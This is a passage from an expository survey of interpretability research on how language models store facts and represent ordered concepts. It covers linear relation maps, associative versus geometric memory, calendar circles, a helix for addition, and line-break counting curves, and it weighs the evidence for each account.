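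Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for a majority of subjects. Adding a fixed vector without multiplying by a matrix was less accurate, and so was reading the answer directly from the middle layer. The maps also failed when they applied them to the subject's initial embedding, before the model had added any facts to it.

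The success rate varied greatly between similar relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hernandez and colleagues' method worked for over 80% of countries when the fact was the country's largest city, but for under 30% of stars when the fact was the star's constellation. The method also failed for companies and their chief executives. Since the tests included only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, the model must retrieve these facts in some way that a single map doesn't capture.

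To test whether the model uses these directions, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they computed the change in **s** that, according to the map, turns "trumpet" into "guitar":

Δ**s** = *W*ᵣ⁻¹(**o**_guitar − **o**_trumpet).

Edits made with an approximate inverse of the matrix, which keeps only its strongest directions, could control what the model said. The map comes from the model's derivatives at eight examples, so the search is unlikely to find a direction that the model doesn't use.

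### Why some relations are linear

Merullo and colleagues studied whether the difference depends on training data. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data are public. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the data. They then fitted one linear map per relation and measured how often an edit based on the map changed the answer as intended, a score they call causality.

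Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of times the subject and object had appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). It exceeded 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues regard as nearly perfectly linear, when the average number of joint appearances was above about 1,000 in the larger OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo. Some relations were linear at lower counts too.

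The thresholds did not depend on the stage of training. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. If a relation's pairs had passed the threshold by the first point, the relation very probably already had a good linear map.

These results are correlations, so other explanations remain possible. Linearity also correlated strongly with how accurately a model recalled the relation, so frequency might just determine how well the model learns a fact. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that linear representations of common concepts may also be easier for current methods to find. A direct test would train two copies of a model on data that differ only in how often certain pairs appear. With only three models, whether the threshold falls as models grow is also unclear.

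Merullo and colleagues trained a regression that uses the quality of a model's linear maps to estimate how often a term appeared in the training data. The regression also worked on a model with different training data, so it could help estimate what a company trained a model on when the company has published only the weights.

### Entities on a map

The lookup table and Nichani and colleagues' theory both assume that an entity's vector is an arbitrary label. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) disputes this assumption. The paper treats a set of facts as a graph, with entities as nodes and each fact as an edge between two of them. Let Φ(*u*) be the vector of node *u*, and let *f*(*u*)[*v*] be the score the model gives to *v* as the next token after *u*.

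In **associative memory**, the score is high only if *u* and *v* share an edge. The simplest form is

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)ᵀ*W*Φ(*v*), with *W* = the sum of Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ over all edges,

where the vectors Φ are random or perpendicular and carry no information about the graph. The matrix *W* holds all the facts.

In **geometric memory**, the score reflects how close *u* and *v* are in the graph, including pairs that never appeared together in training. The simplest form is

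*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)·Φ(*v*).

There is no separate matrix of facts here, because the positions of the vectors hold them.

A chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D, shows the difference. The training data contain only its three edges, A–B, B–C and C–D. An associative memory with perpendicular vectors gives each of these pairs a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0, so it doesn't encode that A is closer to C than to D.

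The geometric version starts with the edges in a four-by-four table, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. This table is the sum of four simpler tables, each of which is a number, called an eigenvalue, times the outer product of a vector with itself. The eigenvalues are 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62. The vector for 1.62 is (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37), which is positive for all the nodes. The vector for 0.62 is (0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60), which separates the left half of the chain from the right. The signs of the other two vectors flip back and forth along the chain.

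Now keep only the two positive eigenvalues, and multiply each vector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every node gets two coordinates:

- A = (0.473, 0.473)
- B = (0.765, 0.292)
- C = (0.765, −0.292)
- D = (0.473, −0.473)

The table gives the scores that result from multiplying these vectors together.

| Pairs | Steps apart | In the training data | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
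| A–B, B–C, C–D | 1 | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| A–C, B–D | 2 | no | 0 | 0.22 |
| A–D | 3 | no | 0 | 0.00 |

The geometric scores fall with distance, although no training example mentions A together with C or D. For A and C, the two parts that the vectors keep contribute 0.36 and −0.14, and the two discarded parts would have contributed 0.14 and −0.36. All four add up to zero because A and C share no edge. The information about distance thus appears when the memory discards part of the original table.

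This makes recall less precise. B's score with itself is 0.67, higher than its score with A or C, so the network needs another mechanism to avoid outputting B when given B. It can do this by keeping one of the alternating directions with a negative sign. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that some networks do keep these directions, which puts neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Adding an edge from every node to itself in the training data usually removed this zigzag.

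They also use a broader definition of geometric memory, which includes such zigzags, vectors in later layers, and cases where only a probe can recover the distances. This definition is harder to test, because a probe may find traces of the graph that the network does not use.

### Finding a path in a memorised graph

The main test uses a path-star graph, in which thousands of separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained the network on single edges in both directions, and on examples that gave the last node of a path and asked for the whole path from the centre. The second kind of example covered only 75% of the paths. They then tested the network by giving it the last node of a path from the other 25%, for which training had included only the single edges.

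Most of the answer is easy, because each node on a path has only one next node. The first step is hard because the network must choose among up to 10,000 neighbours of the centre, and its only clue is the node at the far end of the path.

If the network stored the edges as a lookup table, it would have to trace the path back from the last node to the centre, one lookup at a time, before it output anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that training should not find this procedure. Training gives feedback only on the final answer, and one mistaken lookup makes that answer as wrong as if every lookup had failed. The feedback therefore doesn't indicate which way to improve, and the number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with the length of the path.

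A 12-layer transformer and a Mamba model of similar size still predicted the first step on unseen paths of 5 to 10 nodes with up to 100% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for guessing among 10,000 paths. Both architectures also succeeded when the path examples gave feedback only on the first step, so they could not have learned the answer from the later steps.

When the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, the same kind of transformer did no better than chance, even with small graphs of 2 to 20 paths. In this setting, a model trained to predict the next token learns to copy the previous node's neighbour from the prompt, which doesn't help it with the first step.

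A possible explanation is that, in both trained networks, the vector of a path's last node was closer to the vector of that path's first node than to those of other paths' first nodes. The network can therefore solve the task by choosing the neighbour of the centre nearest to the node in the prompt, which replaces the exponentially hard search with a single comparison.

This similarity shows that the networks form the geometry, but it is weaker evidence that they use it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also trained a transformer with its entity vectors frozen at random values, and it failed after 50,000 passes through the data. That fits their account, though they call it preliminary, and existing hardness proofs apply to the worst cases in a class of functions, not to this particular task. A more direct test would be to move one node's vector into another path's cluster and check whether the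 answer changes to match.

The result depended on some training choices. On the large graphs, the networks needed to train on edges in both directions, and transformers trained only on forward edges struggled. Adding meaningless pause tokens before the answer sped up learning. On a harder graph, where the paths branched at every node, the transformer still beat chance, but by a much smaller margin when the test paths shared no branches with the training paths.

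### Explanations that do not work

The geometry also appeared when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks only on single edges, so networks can learn the overall structure without path-finding examples. It was even clearer in Mamba than in the transformer. After a short second round of training, a transformer first trained on single edges could learn the first step of a path and reached high accuracy on unseen paths. The accuracy usually collapsed soon afterwards because further training disturbed what the network had stored.

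A lookup table would fit, so a lack of capacity does not explain why the networks learn a geometry instead. A table with 384 dimensions can hold on the order of 384², or about 147,000, pairs, while a graph with 10,000 paths of length 6 has 50,000 edges, or 100,000 counting both directions. On small graphs, networks with frozen vectors learned the edges as a lookup table under the same training setup in which unfrozen networks learned a geometry.

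The lookup table is also quick to learn. A wide three-layer network trained on small graphs learned it in two steps, but took a hundred or more to learn the geometry. This agrees with Nichani and colleagues' proof that one step of training can store facts in such a table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that networks often store facts in a table first and arrange them geometrically later. They compare this with grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data.

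A geometry is not clearly more compact than a lookup table when a graph has about as many edges as nodes, so compactness, the remaining guess, may not explain why networks learn one. For a ring of 15 nodes, a lookup table needs 15·log₂ 15, or about 59 bits, to record every edge in one direction, and twice as many for both. Placing the nodes around a circle takes two coordinates each, or about 87 bits in total. If compactness decided which form a network learns, a network that sees the edges in one direction only should learn the table, but a geometry appeared in small transformers in that case too.

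Noroozizadeh and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every explanation of this sort. Training may be biased toward solutions that are simple in a subtler way, such as ones that still work after small changes to the weights.

Whether a network learns a geometry also depends on how it is initialized and trained. On the 15-node ring, a network with 512 dimensions learned a clear geometry when its vectors started small, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The margin by which each true edge outscored the best false one, counting only the positions of the vectors, was 7.87. When the vectors started fifty times larger and training took small steps, the margin was −0.75 and the network had learned a plain lookup table. Larger training steps, stronger weight decay and more dropout all moved it back towards geometry. How pretrained language models store facts may therefore depend on choices that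 their developers made for other reasons.

### Where the geometry comes from

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a simpler Node2Vec model to see how local edges can produce a global arrangement. The model consists only of one vector per node, so it has no separate matrix in which to store a table. It scores each pair of nodes by multiplying their vectors, as in the chain. The researchers gave it 100 dimensions for graphs of about 15 nodes, so it did not have to simplify for lack of space.

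The model still used only a few directions, and just two for a ring or a square grid. These directions describe the broad layout of the graph, and researchers call the preference for them a spectral bias. Earlier theories attributed this bias to limited width, regularisation or training on distant pairs, but none of these was present.

The update rule suggests why. If the rows of *V* are the node vectors and η is the step size, each training step changes *V* by η*CV*. The matrix *C* is the true next-node probabilities minus the model's current ones, plus the transpose of that difference. At the start of training, the vectors are almost perpendicular, so each node predicts mainly itself.

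In the four-node chain, the eigenvalues of this starting matrix are 0.08, −0.92, −3.08 and −4.08. The first two belong to the broad directions, which are nearly the same as the two used for the chain's coordinates, and the last two belong to the alternating directions. With a step size of 0.1 and a fixed matrix, ten steps would multiply the components along these four directions by 1.08, 0.38, 0.03 and 0.005. The broad directions would remain and the alternating ones would almost vanish, although the model has plenty of room for them.

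During actual training, *C* does not stay fixed. As the vectors become less perpendicular, the eigenvalues of the broad directions rise to zero, and the model stops changing while those directions are still present. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in all their small graphs, but their proof is partial because it assumes that the directions stay the same throughout training, which they saw in experiments but could not derive.

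This explains how a geometry can arise, but not why a deeper network learns it instead of a lookup table, since the simple model cannot build an ordinary table. The transformers' geometry was less tidy than the simple model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the two kinds of memory, but they do not know how to separate them in a deep network.

### How far this reaches into language models

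All the evidence for geometric memory in this sense comes from synthetic graphs and from small or medium-sized networks trained from scratch, the largest with 12 layers and a width of 784. Each entity was a single token, and each fact was a pair of tokens. In text, a name can span several tokens, and different sentences can state the same relation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues write that extending their findings to natural language is far from straightforward. They think a lookup table adequately explains unconnected facts, and that the geometric view becomes necessary only when facts depend on one another.

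Gupta and colleagues found that subject vectors overlap more than random ones, as expected if pretrained models place related entities near each other. But subjects also resemble each other in ways unrelated to stored facts, such as being names, so the overlap is weak evidence for a map of entities. A stronger test would take pairs of subjects that rarely appear together in the training data and compare the angle between their vectors with their distance in a graph of facts.

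### Editing, unlearning and reasoning in several steps

If facts are stored in a lookup table, one can edit a fact by changing one outer product, with side effects that depend on how much the keys overlap. If they are stored in a map of entities, an edit has to move an entity. To remove the link between B and C in the chain, you would set the pair's entry in the table to zero in both directions. On the map, you might move C to D's position, which lowers the score for B and C from 0.50 to 0.22. But this also lowers the score for C and D from 0.50 to 0.45 and the score for A and C from 0.22 to 0, and it gives C and D the same score with B.

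Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work that found editing difficult in networks that had memorised cyclic graphs. They conjecture that editing is difficult wherever memory is geometric, but their own experiments did not include edits.

If models read facts out with linear maps, one can edit a fact by changing the subject's vector, without changing the weights. In the four-number example, changing Miles Davis from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0) changes his instrument to the guitar but not his birthplace, because the two relations use different coordinates. In a real model the relations may share directions, so editing one fact could change another. The edit also lasts for only one run. A permanent change would have to alter the layers that build the vector, which again raises the question of how those layers store the fact.

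The accounts also differ on what it takes to remove a fact permanently. In a lookup table with perpendicular keys, subtracting one outer product removes only that fact. In a map of entities, a deleted link may still be inferable from the positions of neighbouring entities, just as the score for A and C in the chain came from other edges. The same property could lead a model to output links that were absent from its training data.

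Hernandez and colleagues used linear maps to display the answer that each layer's state implies for a given relation, and this sometimes revealed a fact that the model did not output. A model that no longer states a fact may therefore still hold it in the subject's vector, so checking only the output may not show whether the fact is gone.

The three accounts differ most clearly on questions that combine several facts, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. A lookup table needs one lookup per step, in successive layers, and training must somehow teach the intermediate steps. Linear maps have a similar difficulty, because the map for "was born in" produces its answer at the last layer, but the map for the calling code takes the city's enriched vector from a middle layer as input.

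A geometric memory could in principle answer such questions in one step if the right entities lie close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe pretrained models' results on them as limited or mixed, which suggests that these models don't have a good enough map. Other causes are possible. For example, a model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. The researchers avoided this problem in the synthetic graphs by training on both directions of every edge.

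## Do language models compute with circles, helices and curves?

The maps of entities described above appeared in small networks trained on synthetic graphs. Pretrained language models also arrange some concepts in recognisable shapes. The best-studied examples are concepts with a known order, such as days of the week, numbers and positions in a line of text, because researchers can predict where each item should lie.

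The evidence for a circle, helix or curve is sometimes only a plot. A probe that decodes the concept on new inputs is stronger evidence, and an intervention showing that the model uses the shape is the strongest.

### Testing whether a feature needs a plane

Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Real data rarely fit this definition exactly, so they replaced it with two measurements on a two-dimensional cloud of points.

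The **separability index** measures how far the two coordinates are from being independent:

*S*(*f*) = the minimum, over all rotations, of *I*(*a*; *b*).

Here *a* and *b* are the two coordinates after the rotation, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one coordinate reveals about the other. An index of zero means that some rotation makes the coordinates independent.

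The **mixture index** is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin band around a straight line:

*M*(*f*) = the maximum, over all directions *v* and shifts *c*, of P(|*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε√E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²]),

with ε set to 0.1. If two dog breeds each have their own axis and only one breed is present at a time, at least half of the points lie exactly on one axis, so the index is at least 50%. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

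If seven equally likely days are evenly spaced on a circle, either coordinate alone identifies the day in most rotations, so the mutual information between the coordinates is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. It is lowest when one axis passes through a day, because three pairs of days then share the same value on that axis, but it is still 1.95 bits, far from zero. A thin band can hold at most two of the seven days, or 29%. In Engels and colleagues' tests, a synthetic mixture scored 64% on the mixture index, and a synthetic feature that neither test could split scored 18%.

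These tests describe how the points are distributed, not how the model uses them. They also measure irreducibility by degree, so someone has to choose the threshold for calling a feature irreducible.

### Searching for shapes with a sparse autoencoder

To find candidates without guessing them, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then both would have to be active for almost every point, which the training penalty discourages. An autoencoder with vectors to spare spreads many of them around the circle and uses only a few near each point. Neighbouring vectors are then similar to each other, so a group of similar vectors may indicate a circle or another irreducible shape. The search has three steps:

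1. Group the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity.
2. For each group, rebuild the hidden states from that group's vectors alone, leaving out states that activate none of them.
3. Plot the rebuilt states along their main directions of variation, and inspect the plots or apply the two tests.

In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 vectors into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly 500 by hand. Three groups showed circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all 1,000 groups on the two tests combined. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and again found circles for days and months. Tokens about the weekend lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January.

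They found no other group that was both clearly irreducible and easy to interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions or whether the grouping method misses them. At this stage, they had observed the circles but had not shown that the models compute with them.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 day problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but solved only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing, so having a circle is not enough to calculate with it.

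On a circle, adding days is a rotation. Put Monday at 0° and space the days 51.4° apart. Saturday is then at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). Three days correspond to a turn of 154.3°, whose cosine is −0.90 and whose sine is 0.43. The coordinates after the turn are

cos(257.1° + 154.3°) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(0.43) = 0.62,

sin(257.1° + 154.3°) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(0.43) = 0.78.

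This point is at 51.4°, which represents Tuesday. The formula needs no special rule to wrap from Sunday to Monday. But it multiplies a number that depends on the day by one that depends on the duration, and a purely linear layer can't multiply two numbers that both come from the prompt.

The intervention changed the day but kept the duration. The researchers first fitted a linear map from the five main directions of the states at the day's token to the points of a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the circle coordinates to Thursday's exact point and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all prompts. The inserted value came from the circle formula, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention takes it from another prompt, so the experiment tested the circular shape itself.

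In the early layers of both Mistral and Llama, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire state. It usually worked better than replacing the five main directions with their values from the other prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day scored 2.58 higher on average than the original answer, making it about 13 times as probable.

The plane that the autoencoder search found worked nearly as well, with a difference of 2.01. It also transferred better between layers. When the researchers applied both layer 8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the directly fitted one left the two answers about equal. The autoencoder was trained on general text, not on these prompts, so this is good evidence that the plane is part of the model and not a product of the fitting.

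They also inserted points off the circle in Mistral, at 100 angles and at distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the normal radius. The answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

### What the calendar circles leave unexplained

These results show that Mistral and Llama use the circle for the starting day, but not that they add by rotating it. At the last token, where the answer forms, no circle was visible in the main directions of variation. Engels and colleagues found a clear circle ordered by the answer in layer 25 of Mistral, but only after subtracting everything that a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. They did not intervene on this circle, and they suggest only that the model may compute it with trigonometry.

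When Engels and colleagues edited the circle, they replaced the rest of the state with its average, because other parts of the state might hold a backup copy of the day and override the edit. With the rest averaged out, the circle was enough to produce much of the model's behaviour on these prompts, but the model may normally use other parts of the state too.

Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month too early, one was two months too early and one was a month too late. Of its 18 wrong answers about days, 13 were one day too early. A rotation that falls slightly short would produce such errors, but so would counting the starting month or day as the first. Of Llama's 20 wrong answers about days, 18 were "Tuesday" or "Thursday" whatever the question, which a slightly inaccurate rotation doesn't explain.

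### A helix for numbers

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so one circle cannot represent it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers varied along a line, but they also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described the vector of a number *a* as a linear function of

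*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this a generalised helix. With one period, it would be shaped like a spiral staircase, circling as it climbs. With four periods, it goes around four circles at once while moving along a single line.

Each circle gives part of the information needed to identify a number. Suppose the problem is 27 + 35. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, and their sum, 223.2°, is the position of 62. Neighboring numbers are hard to tell apart on the period-100 circle alone, because 62 and 63 are only 3.6° apart there, but they are 36° apart on the period-10 circle. Since 62 and 162 have the same position on both circles, the line is needed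 to distinguish them.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. The table gives the rise in the right answer's score at the layer where it was largest. It also gives the rise from restoring the entire state and from two alternative fits with nine terms each, one using the main directions of variation and the other using powers of the number.

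| Task | Entire state | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect and did better than both alternatives. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answers, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. In three of the other tasks, however, the helix did worse than the nine main directions, so the number vectors must contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

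Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J it has four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 read the answer from this helix.

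Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for *a* + *b* fitted the last token's states better than 27 principal components.

Interventions thus support the claim that language models represent numbers as a helix when they add. The evidence that they add by rotating the helix is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix for the answer as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm, but a model could also produce that helix in another way. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different procedure, the Pizza algorithm, on the same circles. Earlier work that Kantamneni and Tegmark cite concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons.

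### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of a computation with curves. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as source code or old emails. The model receives tokens rather than characters, and its input doesn't include the length of each token or the width of the line.

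In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line has reached 42 characters, ending in "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model must output a line break. The word "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to only 46 characters. The computation has four steps.

The first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Several attention heads each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens, which average about four characters. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break and outputs a low count. Further along, it attends to the recent tokens instead and outputs a higher count, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. The output of each first-layer head lies nearly on a straight line, and the sum of these outputs forms a curve.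 Five such heads explain 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across the two layers explain 97%.

**Representing the count.** The researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in that space. Ten dictionary vectors lie along the curve. Each is active for a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. The curve also ripples, so vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for still more distant counts are slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples arise when many ordered points have to stay distinguishable in few dimensions.

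To detect the end of a line, the model also counts the width of earlier lines and stores it at their line breaks, on a curve similar to the one for the current line's count. Certain attention heads compare the two counts. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The current token's query therefore matches the key at the line break only when the end of the line is near.

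A circle shows why this works for any width. If each character takes up 2°, a count of *i* is at 2*i*° and a width of *k* is at 2*k*°. If the head turns the count forward by 16°, or eight characters, the match between the two is cos(2(*k* − *i* − 8)°). The match is 1 when eight characters remain, as at count 42 in a line of 50 or count 92 in a line of 100, and it falls to 0.5 when 38 remain. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, which would give 2,100 for the first line and 9,200 for the second.

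In the real model, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the rotation and were almost perfectly aligned at the offset after it. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this structure. One head is not enough because its output is about the same for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model uses about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

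Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. The model can therefore compare them linearly to decide whether to break the line. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" and the space before it need 9, so the difference is −1 and the line should break. "Tin" and its space need 4, so the difference is 4 and the word fits. A flat boundary fitted to the average states separated real cases fairly well, ranking a token that should be a line break above one that should not 91% of the time.

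### How interventions support the line-break account

The model stores the count along a curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe could explain 98.5% of the variance in the count. A good linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a model stores a quantity along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model uses the curve. They removed the six-dimensional subspace from one early layer, which greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. They also replaced the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Both tests also worked for the number of characters remaining, which needs only two dimensions.

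The evidence for the rotation comes mainly from the heads' weights and attention patterns, but an experiment also supports it indirectly. Some of the counting heads also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads divided their attention between it and the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line break as it had before. They then inserted 180 different two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and a few, mainly related to code, badly disrupted the prediction. Strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to lower the probability of a new one more.

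The evidence here is the best for any curve in a pretrained model, since each step has a geometric description and interventions confirm the two counts the computation depends on. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles words of more than one token. They also chose a task that the model does well and that involves a simple number, so the method may be harder to apply to concepts without an obvious scale. They first trained simple probes and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned what to look for only after examining the dictionary vectors.

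### Comparing candidate shapes automatically

These studies each started from one shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, built a method that compares several shapes on the same data. The user describes each shape by the distances it implies between items. The method then looks for a linear projection of the hidden states to three dimensions that reproduces these distances, and scores it on held-out examples:

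stress = Σ(distance in the projection − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)².

A stress of zero is a perfect fit. For dates, let 0 be the start of the year and 1 the end. On a line, early February (0.1) is 0.4 from early July (0.5) and 0.8 from late November (0.9). On a circle of radius 1, those distances are 1.90 and 1.18, so early February is closer to late November than to early July. The hidden states can't fit both patterns equally well.

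The researchers compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle and a set of equidistant clusters. The prompts described three people and asked, for example, who took the bus first or who naps latest. They mainly tested versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and also checked larger Llama models with up to 70 billion.

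Dates formed a circle, and other concepts formed lines or clusters. The shapes were stable across model families and sizes, but they changed with the question. When prompts gave the same facts, asking who was born in spring instead of who was born first changed the shape of the states at the end of the prompt.

Different shapes often had similar scores, so Tiblias and colleagues accepted a shape only if it beat all the alternatives in a statistical test over repeated splits of the data. Even then, the method can only find the best shape on its list.

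Their evidence that models use the shapes comes from adding noise to the subspace of the best-fitting shape. This consistently impaired the answers, while the same noise in a random subspace had a negligible effect. But a random subspace of a few dimensions contains very little information of any kind, so almost any informative subspace would have passed this test. The shapes were decoded on new examples, and the intervention shows that their subspaces affect the answers, but it does not show that the models depend on the shape itself, such as a circle.

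### Steering along curves and straight lines

Steering vectors move a model's state in a straight line, so if a concept's values lie on a curve, steering from one value to another takes the state off the curve along the way. For example, on a circle of radius 1, the straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre, while the path along the circle passes through (0.71, 0.71).

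In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from normal distributions, for example one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The hidden states for different means formed one curve, and those for different standard deviations formed another.

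Linear probes identified which of nine means the model had inferred with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a direction that distinguished 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs of means further from these, as expected if the curve bends, since no single direction runs along all of it.

They then steered states with a mean of 300 towards 500, while trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. Moving halfway along the straight line towards the states for 700 changed the mean to 500 but made the predicted distribution much wider. Steering along the direction of a linear probe also distorted the output. Moving along the fitted curve changed the mean and kept the distribution close to its original width. Probe steering that followed the probes' changing directions also kept the width steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

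The failure of straight steering is more informative than the success of steering along the curve. Steering along the curve was likely to give the right distributions, because the curve runs through average states that the model had reached while predicting them, taken from the last layer, which feeds directly into the output. Straight steering could also have worked if the states for different means had lain on a line, but it failed. Intervention therefore confirmed that the decoded shape matters, at least in the last layer of a small model. Sarfati and colleagues restrict their claims to numerical settings, because continuous scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

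*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a task closer to recall. A language model reads a random walk over a graph whose nodes are arbitrary tokens, and has to learn from the prompt which tokens are neighbours. The paper fitted a two-dimensional surface to the model's hidden states. Steering along each coordinate of the surface changed one dimension of the graph independently of the other. Steering in a straight line "teleported" between nodes instead of moving smoothly. These results are averages over only five prompts.

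### State space models and recurrent networks

The calendar circles, the number helix and the counting curve all come from transformers. The evidence about other architectures is much less direct.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and compared its features with those of Pythia-70M, a small transformer. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature active on the most similar set of tokens, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a close match and conclude that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts.

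The numbers do not support such a strong conclusion. Similarity was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. The highest score was only 0.41, so two features active on 100 tokens each would share about 58. Nagaraj and colleagues set the threshold for a close match at 0.35 after seeing the scores, and they did not measure how high the best match would be by chance.

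The comparison would also miss a circle. An autoencoder breaks a circle into many vectors, whose arrangement makes it a circle. Matching vectors one at a time by when they are active doesn't compare their arrangement.

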